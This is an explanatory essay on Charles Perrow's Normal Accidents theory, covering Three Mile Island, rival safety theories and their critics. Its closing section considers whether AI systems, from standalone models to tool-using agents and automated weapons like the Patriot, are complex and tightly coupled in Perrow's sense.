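# Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents theory and its use in AI risk arguments

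## How Perrow explained Three Mile Island, and the theory he drew from it

Normal Accidents theory is an account of why some technologies have serious accidents even when competent people try hard to prevent them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and made it widely known through his book *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999). Perrow argued that several small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one in systems whose parts can affect one another in unforeseen ways and whose processes leave no time or slack for recovery. He called the result a normal accident, or system accident. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are built into the system, not that they are frequent. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote (quoted in Ohio University's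 *Book Review* of the 1984 edition). Safety researchers have debated the theory ever since, and writers on AI risk have used it to argue that advanced AI systems will have accidents of the same kind.

Perrow (1925–2019) took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1960 and taught at five universities, the last of them Yale. He studied bureaucracies, capitalism and complex systems, according to his obituary in the New Haven Independent, *Charles Bryce Perrow, 94* (2019). IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident* reports that he had never thought about industrial accidents until the government commission investigating Three Mile Island asked for his help. After reading the reports, Perrow decided that the problem was more fundamental than the faulty machines or careless operators that people at the time blamed for accidents.

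### The accident

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurised water reactor, which has two separate loops of water. High pressure keeps the water in the primary loop liquid as it carries heat from the reactor core to the secondary loop, where the water turns to steam and drives the turbine. On 28 March 1979, perhaps a cupful of water leaked from a seal in the equipment that purifies the secondary water. The leak probably triggered a false signal that stopped two pumps in the secondary loop, and the reactor lost its normal way of removing heat.

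Emergency pumps started at once, as designed, but maintenance staff had closed the valves on both emergency lines two days earlier and nobody had reopened them. An operator confirmed that the pumps were running, but they were pumping against closed valves. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that might have shown the problem, and nobody found it for eight minutes. That was a long time for a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. According to Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), his first published account of the case, its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in competing designs.

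The reactor then shut itself down, which stopped the chain reaction, but radioactive decay continued to produce heat. Pressure in the primary loop had already climbed far enough to open a relief valve, which let some coolant out. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that it had closed, because the light registered only the command sent to the valve, not its position. The light was added after an earlier failure of the same valve, as a cheap safety improvement.

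The stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light were four failures, all within the first thirteen seconds. Perrow noted in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) that three of the four had happened before and that the fourth was the failure of the newly installed light. Staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. However, a week after the accident, the US regulator's preliminary list, in the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), included six human, design and mechanical failures.

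As the loop lost pressure, high-pressure injection pumps began to flood the core with cold water, and the operators cut that flow to about half. They did this to keep the pressurizer from filling with water, as they had been trained to do. The pressurizer is a tank on the primary loop that normally holds water in its lower half and steam in its upper half, and the steam cushions the pipes against shocks. If the tank fills with water, which engineers call "going solid", a shock can break a pipe. The reactor had no gauge for the water level in the core, so the operators judged the coolant by the level in the pressurizer, which was rising. A plain leak should have lowered that level, but steam forming in the core was pushing water up into the tank. The level therefore suggested that there was plenty of coolant, while the falling pressure in the loop suggested the opposite. Even a Babcock & Wilcox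 official who blamed the operators called the indicators' behavior "a mysterious performance".

The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons, about a third of the coolant. Other clues to the problem were hard to interpret. The valve had been leaking for weeks, so readings from its drain pipe were unreliable. The computer's printer jammed, and the printout at one point ran an hour and a half late. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off. The hot zirconium tubes around the fuel reacted with water and produced hydrogen, which later exploded in the containment building, with about half the pressure the building was designed to withstand. An operator testified about the pressure spike: "We kind of wrote it off at the time as possibly instrument malfunction." This was understandable, since other instruments were malfunctioning.

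About two hours into the accident, someone new entered the control room. The people already there had been interpreting each reading on the assumption that the relief valve was shut. The newcomer suspected the valve, and the staff closed a second valve behind it, which stopped the leak. Perrow thought that without this insight the entire core could have melted and breached the containment. Over half of the core did melt, but nobody knew this for years, and in 1981 Perrow still believed it had only been damaged.

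### The warnings nobody acted on

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio. The operators there also saw the pressurizer filling and cut back the injection. They were luckier, because the reactor was running at about nine per cent of capacity and they found the faulty valve before the core was damaged. An engineer whom Babcock & Wilcox sent to investigate wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with this equipment. The memo slowly reached the customer service department, which was mostly concerned with interruptions to service, and stayed there for months. Finally a colleague of the engineers saw the responsible manager at the water cooler and asked about it. The manager replied in passing that it was okay. The colleague could not tell whether this meant no danger of going solid or no danger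 of uncovering the core, and did not pursue the matter.

An engineer named Michelson at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility that was thinking of buying a similar reactor, had also predicted the mechanism. His report described how a leak could make the water level in the pressurizer rise, leading operators to throttle the injection and put the core at risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had the report by November 1977 and did not pass it on. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and answered nine months later that the company had already considered these matters.

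The President's Commission treated all this as a failure of communication, but Perrow disagreed. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, far more than anyone could digest, and the manager at Babcock & Wilcox had been busy with problems the regulator had marked as pressing. In Perrow's view, everyone handled the memos as their jobs required, and two documents out of thousands looked like warnings only after the accident. He also saw a drawback to slack in the industry. Disturbances spread within seconds inside the plant, but its ties to other plants and organizations were loose, which kept the news from Ohio from getting through clearly. But connecting every plant and laboratory tightly would have given them all more signals than they could handle.

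This is the weakest part of his argument. An engineer had described the interaction in advance and it had nearly happened at another plant, so it was hardly unimaginable. Explaining away each missed warning as visible only in hindsight makes the theory very hard to refute. Perrow's narrower point holds up better. Operators who remembered the Davis-Besse memo would still have needed to recognise that they were in that kind of accident, and at Three Mile Island neither the operators nor the experts who came to help did so in time. The right instruction wasn't obvious either. The new rules that followed the accident proved dangerous at another plant several months later, and the final version was closer to the old rules.

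### Why Perrow rejected "operator error"

Babcock & Wilcox blamed the operators, and the President's Commission mainly blamed them too. The Essex Corporation, which studied the human errors for the NRC, blamed the equipment design, the way the control room presented information, the emergency procedures and the training. Perrow agreed with Essex, for reasons that applied beyond this one plant.

Perrow argued that most operator errors are "retrospective", meaning that a judgement becomes an error only once people know how things turned out. Inquiries follow only the departures from the manual that fail, so the record makes departures look worse than they are. The operators at Three Mile Island, however, did what their training prescribed. Some of the vendor's experts shared their fear of going solid and had held up the Davis-Besse memo because of it. One member of the commission observed that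 the operators had to decide about the injection before they could know that cutting it was wrong.

Training could not have closed this gap, because the industry trained its operators on accidents with one main cause. This was sensible, since the possible combinations of several causes are nearly endless, but operators trained this way look for a familiar explanation. According to Ohio University's summary, an operator makes a tentative guess, finds that the next few readings fit it, and forgets that it was a guess. Later readings that contradict the guess then seem mysterious or look like the result of broken instruments.

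Perrow acknowledged that operators make plain mistakes, such as leaving the emergency valves closed. But the plant had one or two thousand valves, and its staff expected to find one or two of them out of position at times for no good reason. He doubted that better-educated operators would change this.

Perrow also thought the owners had an interest in blaming the operators, because they could then retrain the operators and keep the plant as it was. In *Accidents, Normal*, he wrote that investigators make it easier to blame operators when they find certain conditions at the site of an accident and declare them the cause, without looking at plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

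### Complexity and coupling

In 1981 Perrow used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as near synonyms. In his 1984 book he distinguished them, and his theory depends on that distinction.

Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Perrow's table in the encyclopedia article gives eight markers. In a complex system, the parts are close together, and one component may serve several others, so its failure affects them all (a common-mode connection). The subsystems interlock, there are few substitutes, and the process contains feedback loops. The controls are numerous and affect one another. Operators get their information indirectly, such as from a light that shows the command sent to a valve rather than the valve's position, and they only partly understand the process. In a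 linear system, the parts are spread out, each control does one thing, and people can see what is happening.

A tightly coupled system has no slack. Its processes cannot wait, as when a steam generator boils dry in two or three minutes. The steps must happen in a fixed order, only one method will reach the goal, and supplies, equipment and staff are limited. Designers have to build in any buffers, backups and substitutes beforehand, whereas people running a loosely coupled system can find new ones when they need them.

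Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) add in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that parts working exactly as intended can also interact unsafely, a possibility that Perrow's focus on failures leaves out. The operators' correct response to an accurate but misleading reading is close to an example.

Perrow crossed the two variables to make a chart of four cells, and placed some two dozen industries and institutions on it.

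| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what is happening but may be unable to stop the damage from spreading to the next part. A university has many unexpected interactions, and even values them, but it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. On an assembly line, a failure in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. Of these four, only the nuclear plant has both properties: failures combine in ways that baffle the staff, and the damage spreads before they have worked out what is happening.

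A system's position on the chart can change. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in narrow separate lanes, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. Perrow also placed systems by judgement, which could be wrong. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he treated the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail when the date rolled over to 2000, as the quintessential normal accident of the age. Many systems did fail, but the failures did not spread. Perrow gave much of the credit to earlier repair work, but also conceded that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought".

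### Most accidents are not normal accidents

The theory covers fewer disasters than people often assume. Perrow distinguished normal accidents from component failure accidents, in which something breaks or someone makes a mistake and the consequences are foreseeable. Component failure accidents are far more common and are preventable. In 1981 he had called them "discrete" accidents and remarked that owners prefer the label because they can fix a discrete fault and keep the system. Two months after Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox argued at a press conference that it was this kind of accident, involving one failed valve and a crew that did not follow procedure.

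Perrow later concluded that the Bhopal chemical leak, the Challenger explosion, the Chernobyl reactor fire and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. In the purest normal accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong, so Three Mile Island is an imperfect example. Perrow himself wrote that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He claimed that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had, but he inferred this from the plant's design, and one accident at a carelessly run plant cannot establish it.

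Safety devices do not easily solve the problem, because they are also parts of the system. The misleading light was one such device, and the backup for cooling the reactor by returning liquid from an auxiliary building was another. The supervisor feared that the backup would leak, so the staff vented radioactive gas to the atmosphere instead. When investigators asked about adding a gauge for the water level in the core, a Babcock & Wilcox official hesitated, saying the gauge would make other problems worse.

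### Who should be in charge

The two variables also make conflicting demands on management. A tightly coupled process moves fast and allows one sequence of steps, so someone at the top, with a view of the entire system, has to give orders that everyone follows at once. Complexity calls for the opposite arrangement. Small failures interact in odd ways at particular spots, and only the operators on the spot have a chance of making sense of them, which they cannot do if they must wait for permission or stick to a script. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to be centralised and decentralised at the same time. (Researchers on so-called high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious failures, think that some manage it.)

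In practice, he found, risky systems tended towards central control, because designers and managers like to keep power for themselves. He admitted that immediate central responses to failures also had advantages. The only solution he saw was to redesign the system so that it needed less of either property, and to accept lower efficiency. His example was Canada's reactors, which were reportedly more forgiving and much less efficient than the American ones. The American design came from the nuclear navy, which wanted a small reactor, and the power companies scaled it up to save money. For a few technologies, he thought even redesign would not be enough, and he proposed giving them up.

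### Reason's slices of cheese

The best-known rival explanation of accidents comes from the British psychologist James Reason. People now call it the Swiss cheese model, though Reason did not yet use that name in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). In this model, a hazardous system has several defences, one behind another like slices of cheese, and each has holes. An accident requires a "trajectory of opportunity", a moment when the holes line up and the hazard passes through them all.

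Some of the holes are active failures, the slips and violations of people at the controls. More are latent failures, which are decisions by designers, managers and maintenance staff that lie dormant until something triggers them. Reason cited an industry analysis that found 387 root causes for 180 events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. Operators had initiated only about 8% of these causes. That figure matches the share of causes labelled "failure to follow procedures" (16% of the 52% that involved human performance), so it depends on counting an operator's ignorance as a fault in training, as Perrow would have done.

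The picture suggests that more slices mean more safety, and this is true as long as the holes are independent. Suppose a plant has two safeguards, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, both fail together once in 10,000 demands:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now add a shared cause, say a single maintenance routine, that disables both safeguards once in 1,000 demands. They can fail together through the shared cause, or by coincidence when it is absent:

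0.001 + (0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011

Joint failure is now about eleven times as likely. An engineer who tested each safeguard alone would hardly notice, because each one's failure rate has risen only from 1% to about 1.1%. Adding a third, equally reliable safeguard that is exposed to the same routine would cut the joint failure rate only from about 11 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000, whereas simply multiplying the three failure rates would give one in a million. These numbers are invented, but Three Mile Island had a failure of this type. The plant had two emergency lines, each with its own valve, and one round of maintenance closed both valves.

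Reason and Perrow both held that disasters in well-defended systems come from several failures together, none of which would have been enough alone, and that operators are rarely the main cause. Reason cited Perrow's book, and expected complex and tightly coupled systems to hold more latent failures than simple ones. He also accepted that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who run it, so he did not think of the slices in his Swiss cheese model as inert.

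Reason and Perrow disagreed about what anyone can find out before an accident. Reason granted that nobody can foresee all the local events that might trigger one. But he thought an organisation with enough access and knowledge could find and fix latent failures, such as understaffing, bad procedures or poor maintenance, without guessing which accident they would contribute to. Perrow agreed that this would prevent many ordinary accidents. He did not think it could eliminate normal accidents, because they arise from combinations of small faults, and no plant is ever free of those.

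## Whether good organisation or good engineering can prevent normal accidents

Perrow concluded from the design of certain systems that they would eventually fail. In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to learn why some organisations running hazardous systems rarely failed. Their account, known as high-reliability theory, is still the main alternative to Perrow's. Safety engineers later objected to both theories.

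### Organisations that rarely fail

The founders of high reliability theory were the political scientist Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts of Berkeley's business school and Gene Rochlin, who had trained as a physicist. The psychologist Karl Weick worked with them. They studied the US air traffic control system, Pacific Gas and Electric Company's electricity operations, and peacetime flying on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. According to *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011), they picked these cases for their outstanding records and never meant to draw a representative sample.

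The utility's operators and the air traffic controllers relied on long training, careful selection and stable teams. Controllers also kept wide safety margins, such as a fixed minimum of five miles between aircraft. The carriers could not rely on either approach. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes a crowded, moving deck where a very young crew handled fuelled jets and live bombs. Half the officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed every forty months. Probably nobody in the navy knew every task involved, and no manual explained how to fit the tasks together.

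The researchers credited the ships' safety partly to this turnover. Training never stopped, so nearly everyone aboard was teaching one job while learning another, and newcomers kept questioning old routines. The researchers also credited redundancy among people. Before each landing, the crew had to set four engines that brake the cables, matching them to the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. As many as a dozen people around the ship listened to the settings and reacted when something sounded wrong. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had caught 250,000 landings, which took about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced crew members thought six or seven errors that serious had occurred across the whole US fleet in twenty years.

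Perrow had doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once. The Berkeley group answered that authority can shift with the situation. Aircraft carriers had a steep hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations on seeing danger, without asking anyone, and nobody punished a sailor who turned out to be wrong. Officers from different units argued over the next day's flying until they agreed, and seldom needed a direct order. Weick and colleagues later called the general habit "deference to expertise", meaning that in a crisis the decision goes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

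The group's description of life on a carrier is convincing. It has much weaker evidence that the practices it describes caused the good safety record, because the researchers chose organisations that had succeeded and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed. Their closest comparison was a carrier that lost two weeks of preparation to budget cuts and had to finish its training during a demanding exercise, where the observers saw the risks to crew and equipment rise. Naval flying did become safer over the decades. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives US Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. But those totals are not adjusted for how much the navy flew, and the navy also introduced angled decks and better landing aids in the same period.

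Bourrier reports that Perrow accused the researchers of getting too close to the people they studied. They had gone to sea with the crews for five to ten days at a time over three years, and La Porte was a former Marine attack pilot. The charge has some merit, but Perrow worked mainly from documents written after accidents, and he had himself complained that hindsight distorts them. His main reply was that good practices reduce ordinary failures but cannot rule out normal accidents. La Porte denied that the two theories competed and described his group's work as a follow-up to Perrow's.

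Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, points out that Perrow's position is unusual. Most theories of disaster assume that warnings come first and that a better organisation would notice them, but in Perrow's theory the few small faults that are about to combine can't be identified in advance.

### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan set the two schools up as rivals in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He derived predictions from each about organisations that handle extreme hazards, then compared those predictions with the record of US nuclear forces.

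| | High-reliability theory | Normal Accidents theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders' priorities** | Leaders who put safety first can achieve it | Safety has to compete with other goals and interests |
| **Backups** | Duplication makes a reliable system from unreliable parts | Duplication adds complexity and encourages risk-taking |
| **Culture and training** | Well-trained people act correctly without orders | Nobody can train for an accident nobody has imagined |
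| **Learning** | Organisations learn from errors and near misses | Blame, secrecy and self-interest distort the lessons |

Sagan thought the nuclear forces were a hard case for Perrow's theory, since they had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents. He nevertheless found a long series of near misses. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, so it sounded the klaxon that was the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice drills during the alert, so they assumed war had started. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with flashing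 lights.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory was the better explanation of his findings. Perrow agreed, and in *Accidents, Normal* he credited Sagan with strengthening the theory by stressing how little people can work out under great uncertainty, and how much group interests inside the military had made training ineffective and kept units from learning from accidents.

No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, however. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, remark that Sagan's near misses can be read as proof of luck or of sturdy defences. The Volk Field incident supports both readings. A safety device and a wiring error combined in a way nobody had planned for, and an alert officer on the spot stopped what followed, much as Weick would have hoped. Sagan did not think the officers incompetent. In a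 passage quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that they had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected.

### When the backup causes the accident

Sagan's most original point was that redundancy, on which the Berkeley group relied heavily, can itself cause accidents. From 1961 the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken line. On 21 January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed on the ice about seven miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit the radar, it could have caused the kind of false alarm it was there to prevent, because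 headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, as it expected to in a Soviet attack.

A safety device also caused an accident in civilian nuclear power. Engineers had fitted a piece of zirconium inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. According to Dulac and colleagues, it broke off in 1966 and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

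Sagan later applied the argument to the guards at nuclear sites, and gave three reasons why hiring more of them might make a site less secure. Guards may slack off because they count on one another (he called this social shirking). Managers who feel safer may take more risks (overcompensation). And one cause may defeat several guards together, or a new guard may turn out to be the thief (common-mode error). If one guard in a thousand is a potential thief, the chance that a site employs at least one rises quickly with the number it hires. For 50 guards it is

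1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system while adding guards to it, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is wrong to treat guards like spare parts that do not affect each other, and thought the same applied wherever managers decide how many people to put on a safety-critical task.

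This does not mean that redundancy usually backfires. On the carriers, separate teams set the four arresting engines by hand in separate compartments, so a single mistake could make all four settings wrong only if it came from the control tower, where other people were checking. Leveson and colleagues sensibly argue that duplication protects well against random failures of individual parts but poorly against design errors, which the duplicates share.

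### The engineers' objection

Nancy Leveson, a system safety expert at MIT, and her co-authors think Perrow and the Berkeley group both paid too little attention to engineering.

Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow called accidents inevitable because he considered only one remedy, adding backups. If that were the only way to make a plant safer, every improvement would bring new trouble, because backups add complexity. But engineers have better and cheaper methods. They can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that need not touch, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong ones. They also don't have to foresee every accident. A ship's designers can provide lifeboats without listing all the ways the ship might sink.

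This objection is right about the methods but somewhat unfair to Perrow, who also recommended redesign. In *Accidents, Normal*, he complained that there was no engineering need to put spent-fuel storage pools on top of nuclear plants. The disagreement is about how often a redesign is possible with trade-offs people will accept. Dulac and colleagues believe that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, while Perrow expected owners to refuse the loss of efficiency.

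Engineers can also be wrong about their own safety features. Downer's example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet in 1988. One flight attendant died. Boeing had divided the skin into ten-inch panels so that a tear would open a single flap and release the pressure safely, and the industry believed that inspectors would find cracks long before they became dangerous. These beliefs were reasonable, based on tests and theory, but false. Downer calls this an epistemic accident. It differs from Perrow's normal accidents because it doesn't require an unlikely coincidence of small faults and because engineers can learn something useful from it, but no amount of care would have ruled it out.

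Leveson and her co-authors object that the organisations the Berkeley group studied were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited contact between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. La Porte and a colleague had themselves written that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. If Leveson and her co-authors are right, Perrow would have predicted the good record of these organisations.

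The same point weakens the Berkeley group's argument about authority. A sailor who stops a landing can only make things safer, because the aircraft goes round again over an empty sea. At a busy airport, however, pilots who broke off a landing have come close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Operators can safely act on their own when they know which action is safe. At Three Mile Island, nobody knew whether the danger was too much water or too little, so permission to act without orders would not have helped them choose the right action.

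Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow's chart does not match the accident records. It places nuclear weapons and airliners in the dangerous corner even though they have few accidents, and places mining and manufacturing, which have many, elsewhere. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Perrow predicted where system accidents would occur, not where the most people would get hurt, and he attributed accidents in mines and factories mainly to component failures. Leveson and colleagues cite refineries and chemical plants as dangerous kinds of manufacturing, but Perrow had put chemical plants in the dangerous corner with nuclear power.

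In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow conceded that he might have judged some systems complex and tightly coupled partly because he knew they had system accidents. He saw no way around this "possible circularity" except for others to test his scheme for classifying systems on new cases, with stricter definitions.

### Whether anything could refute the theory

Andrew Hopkins made a broader attack in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), arguing that the theory covers very few accidents, that its concepts are too vague to identify which ones, and that it has little use for policy. Perrow had always accepted that the theory covers few accidents, but he thought governments could use it to decide which systems to shrink, move, redesign or close. Hopkins also said that recent attempts to bring in power and group interests had replaced the theory instead of extending it.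 That criticism seems fair. If a base has accidents because its officers hide mistakes, complexity and coupling explain little about them. Two years later, Bourrier notes, Hopkins argued that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident.

Other critics doubt that any evidence could count against Perrow's theory. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, argue that a normal accident could still happen however long a system has run safely, and that an analyst can often make an accident count as normal or not by changing where "the system" ends. They would still teach the theory to designers because, even if it is a truism, people do not act as though they believe it.

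Some arithmetic shows how serious the first problem is. Suppose a type of plant has one serious accident per thousand years of operation, on average. The chance that a single plant runs for sixty years without one is

e^(−60/1000) ≈ 0.94

so a clean record at one plant is hardly evidence of anything. Perrow's explanation for the scarcity of catastrophes makes refutation harder still. In *Accidents, Normal* he argued that killing thousands of people takes a further run of bad luck, with the right wind, a spark and a crowd nearby. He cited a US government calculation that American plants had 17 chemical releases in 20 years with as much potential to kill as the one at Bhopal, none of which did so. The argument is plausible, but it lets the theory survive both accidents and their absence.

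A theory that predicts a rate can fail, though, and Perrow once offered a rate. In 1981 he forecast about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at nuclear plants within five years. Chernobyl fell just inside that period. So did two clear American near accidents: at Salem in New Jersey the automatic shutdown failed twice in four days in 1983, and in 1985 Davis-Besse, the scene of the 1977 warning, lost all the water supply to its steam generators. If sixteen had been the right average, and the events were independent, the chance of seeing three or fewer would have been

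e^(−16) × (1 + 16 + 16²/2 + 16³/6) ≈ 0.0001

or about one in ten thousand. A more generous list of near accidents would be longer, and since Perrow's term had no sharp boundary, a defender could probably find sixteen. On any ordinary reading the forecast was much too high. Perrow did not retreat. He subtitled a chapter of his 1984 book "Why We Have Not Had More TMIs—But Will Soon", and no American power reactor has melted down since.

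Better tests need many similar plants that differ in complexity and coupling. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), Frederick Wolf noted that researchers had done very few tests of any kind since 1984. His own work compared refineries with each other, which avoids comparing plants as different as bakeries and reactors. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), he studied 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and treated each refinery's available resources as a sign of how tightly coupled it was, since a plant with little to spare has little slack. Reliability was related to resources (p = .01). If there were no relationship, a result at least this strong would occur in about one in a hundred samples.

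Perrow had already welcomed an earlier study by Wolf and a colleague as support for his theory. It is the best quantitative evidence on his side, but it falls short of validating the theory. A refinery short of resources probably also skimps on maintenance and training, so Reason and the Berkeley group would expect the same result. A study would favour Perrow over them only if it showed that complex, tightly coupled plants have more accidents than equally well-managed simpler ones, and that unexpected interactions cause the extra accidents.

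### Ships and airliners

Perrow had more faith in institutions than his reputation suggests. In *Normal Accidents* he contrasted shipping with aviation, which also runs expensive machines through bad weather under commercial pressure. He called shipping an "error-inducing system", meaning that its structure makes mistakes more likely and corrections rarer. Captains had nearly unchecked authority, and owners pressed them to keep to schedule. Owners could register a ship in whichever country had the loosest rules, and insurers spread the losses. The harm fell mostly on sailors, who were poorly organised, or on fish and beaches. Radar improved safety less than its makers hoped because captains used it to go faster in fog.

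Perrow called aviation "error-avoiding". Politicians and executives flew, and crashes frightened away customers, so mistakes quickly hurt airlines and manufacturers. Pilots had a strong union. Independent investigators published their findings, and crews could report their own errors in confidence. Perrow still thought flying was complex and tightly coupled enough to have some system accidents, but he gave these arrangements much of the credit for the low number of crashes.

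By 2001 Perrow considered commercial flying safer than staying at home and "about as safe as anything risky can be". Even so, he wrote that the growth of air travel guaranteed catastrophic accidents every month, most of them preventable. Traffic grew enormously, yet in 2017 no commercial passenger jet anywhere had a fatal crash. Aviation's institutions had achieved more than he thought they could, in an industry he had placed among the most accident-prone. He did not expect nuclear power or chemicals to improve in the same way, because the people most at risk from those industries are bystanders, who cannot take their business elsewhere.

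## Whether AI systems are complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense

Perrow classified whole systems, such as a reactor or an airliner, but "AI" is not a single system in that sense. A trained model on a server, a car steered by a model and a stock market full of trading programs differ in nearly every feature he used to judge complexity and coupling. In *Accidents, Normal* he listed global financial markets as a possible new risky system and described software failures as a danger people were only starting to recognise, but he did not analyse either. The table below applies his main markers at three levels.

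| | Trained model alone | Model acting through tools | Many agents and firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared parts** | The same network produces every answer | One agent may control email, files and payments | Many firms rely on a few models and cloud services |
| **What operators can see** | Outputs, but little of the process behind them | Logs of actions, often too long to read | Each firm sees only its own part |
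| **Time to intervene** | Until someone uses the answer | Seconds to days, depending on permissions | Milliseconds in trading, often days elsewhere |
| **Substitutes** | Another model, or a person | Manual work, if staff can still do it | Usually several, unless firms share a supplier |

### A trained model

A large model has most of the markers of complexity. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, give machine translation as an example. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, and engineers could check each result before it reached the next step. Now one neural network does the whole job without those checkpoints. The paper also mentions the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3, but by complexity Perrow meant interactions that operators cannot follow, not size alone.

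*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) rejects the view that a model is a single component with no parts to interact, because such a model combines a vast number of components, inputs and human decisions. This is right, at least for practical purposes, since calling the model one component does not help an engineer find out why it failed.

The model, however, is loosely coupled. An answer has no effect until somebody uses it, and that person can wait, ask again or check elsewhere. On Perrow's chart, the model would sit near the university. Bianchi and colleagues also judged the AI of their time to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because "few systems pipe models together", though they expected this to change. They added two properties to Perrow's framework: availability, since far more people can run a model than build a reactor, and incompleteness, since models work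 only up to some level of accuracy and often fail on unfamiliar data.

Bianchi and colleagues mostly treat coupling as the number of connections between models, but Perrow was concerned with slack. Two connected models are still loosely coupled if a person checks what passes between them. The paper's remedy for a car that takes instructions through a language model is a confirmation screen, which keeps the connection and adds a delay.

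### A model that acts

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, applied Perrow's theory to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). His main military example is the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on radars. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft failed to correct the mistake. The operator accepted the classification and authorised the shot, which killed the crew.

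The army then kept its Patriots on standby. On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready", apparently without realising or remembering that it was set to fire automatically. It launched a missile, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators could not explain why the missile had homed in on that aircraft.

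Scharre treats both shootdowns as normal accidents, but only the second comes close to being one. The first involved an identification system that had performed badly in many exercises, and a Pentagon task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An army investigation criticised the Patriot crews' culture of "trusting the system without question". Scharre counts the operator as an independent safeguard, but an operator who just accepts the computer's classification adds no independent check. In the second shootdown, a precaution taken after the first combined with an automatic setting and a false signal in a way the crew did not foresee. Even so, better training on what "ready" did might have prevented it.

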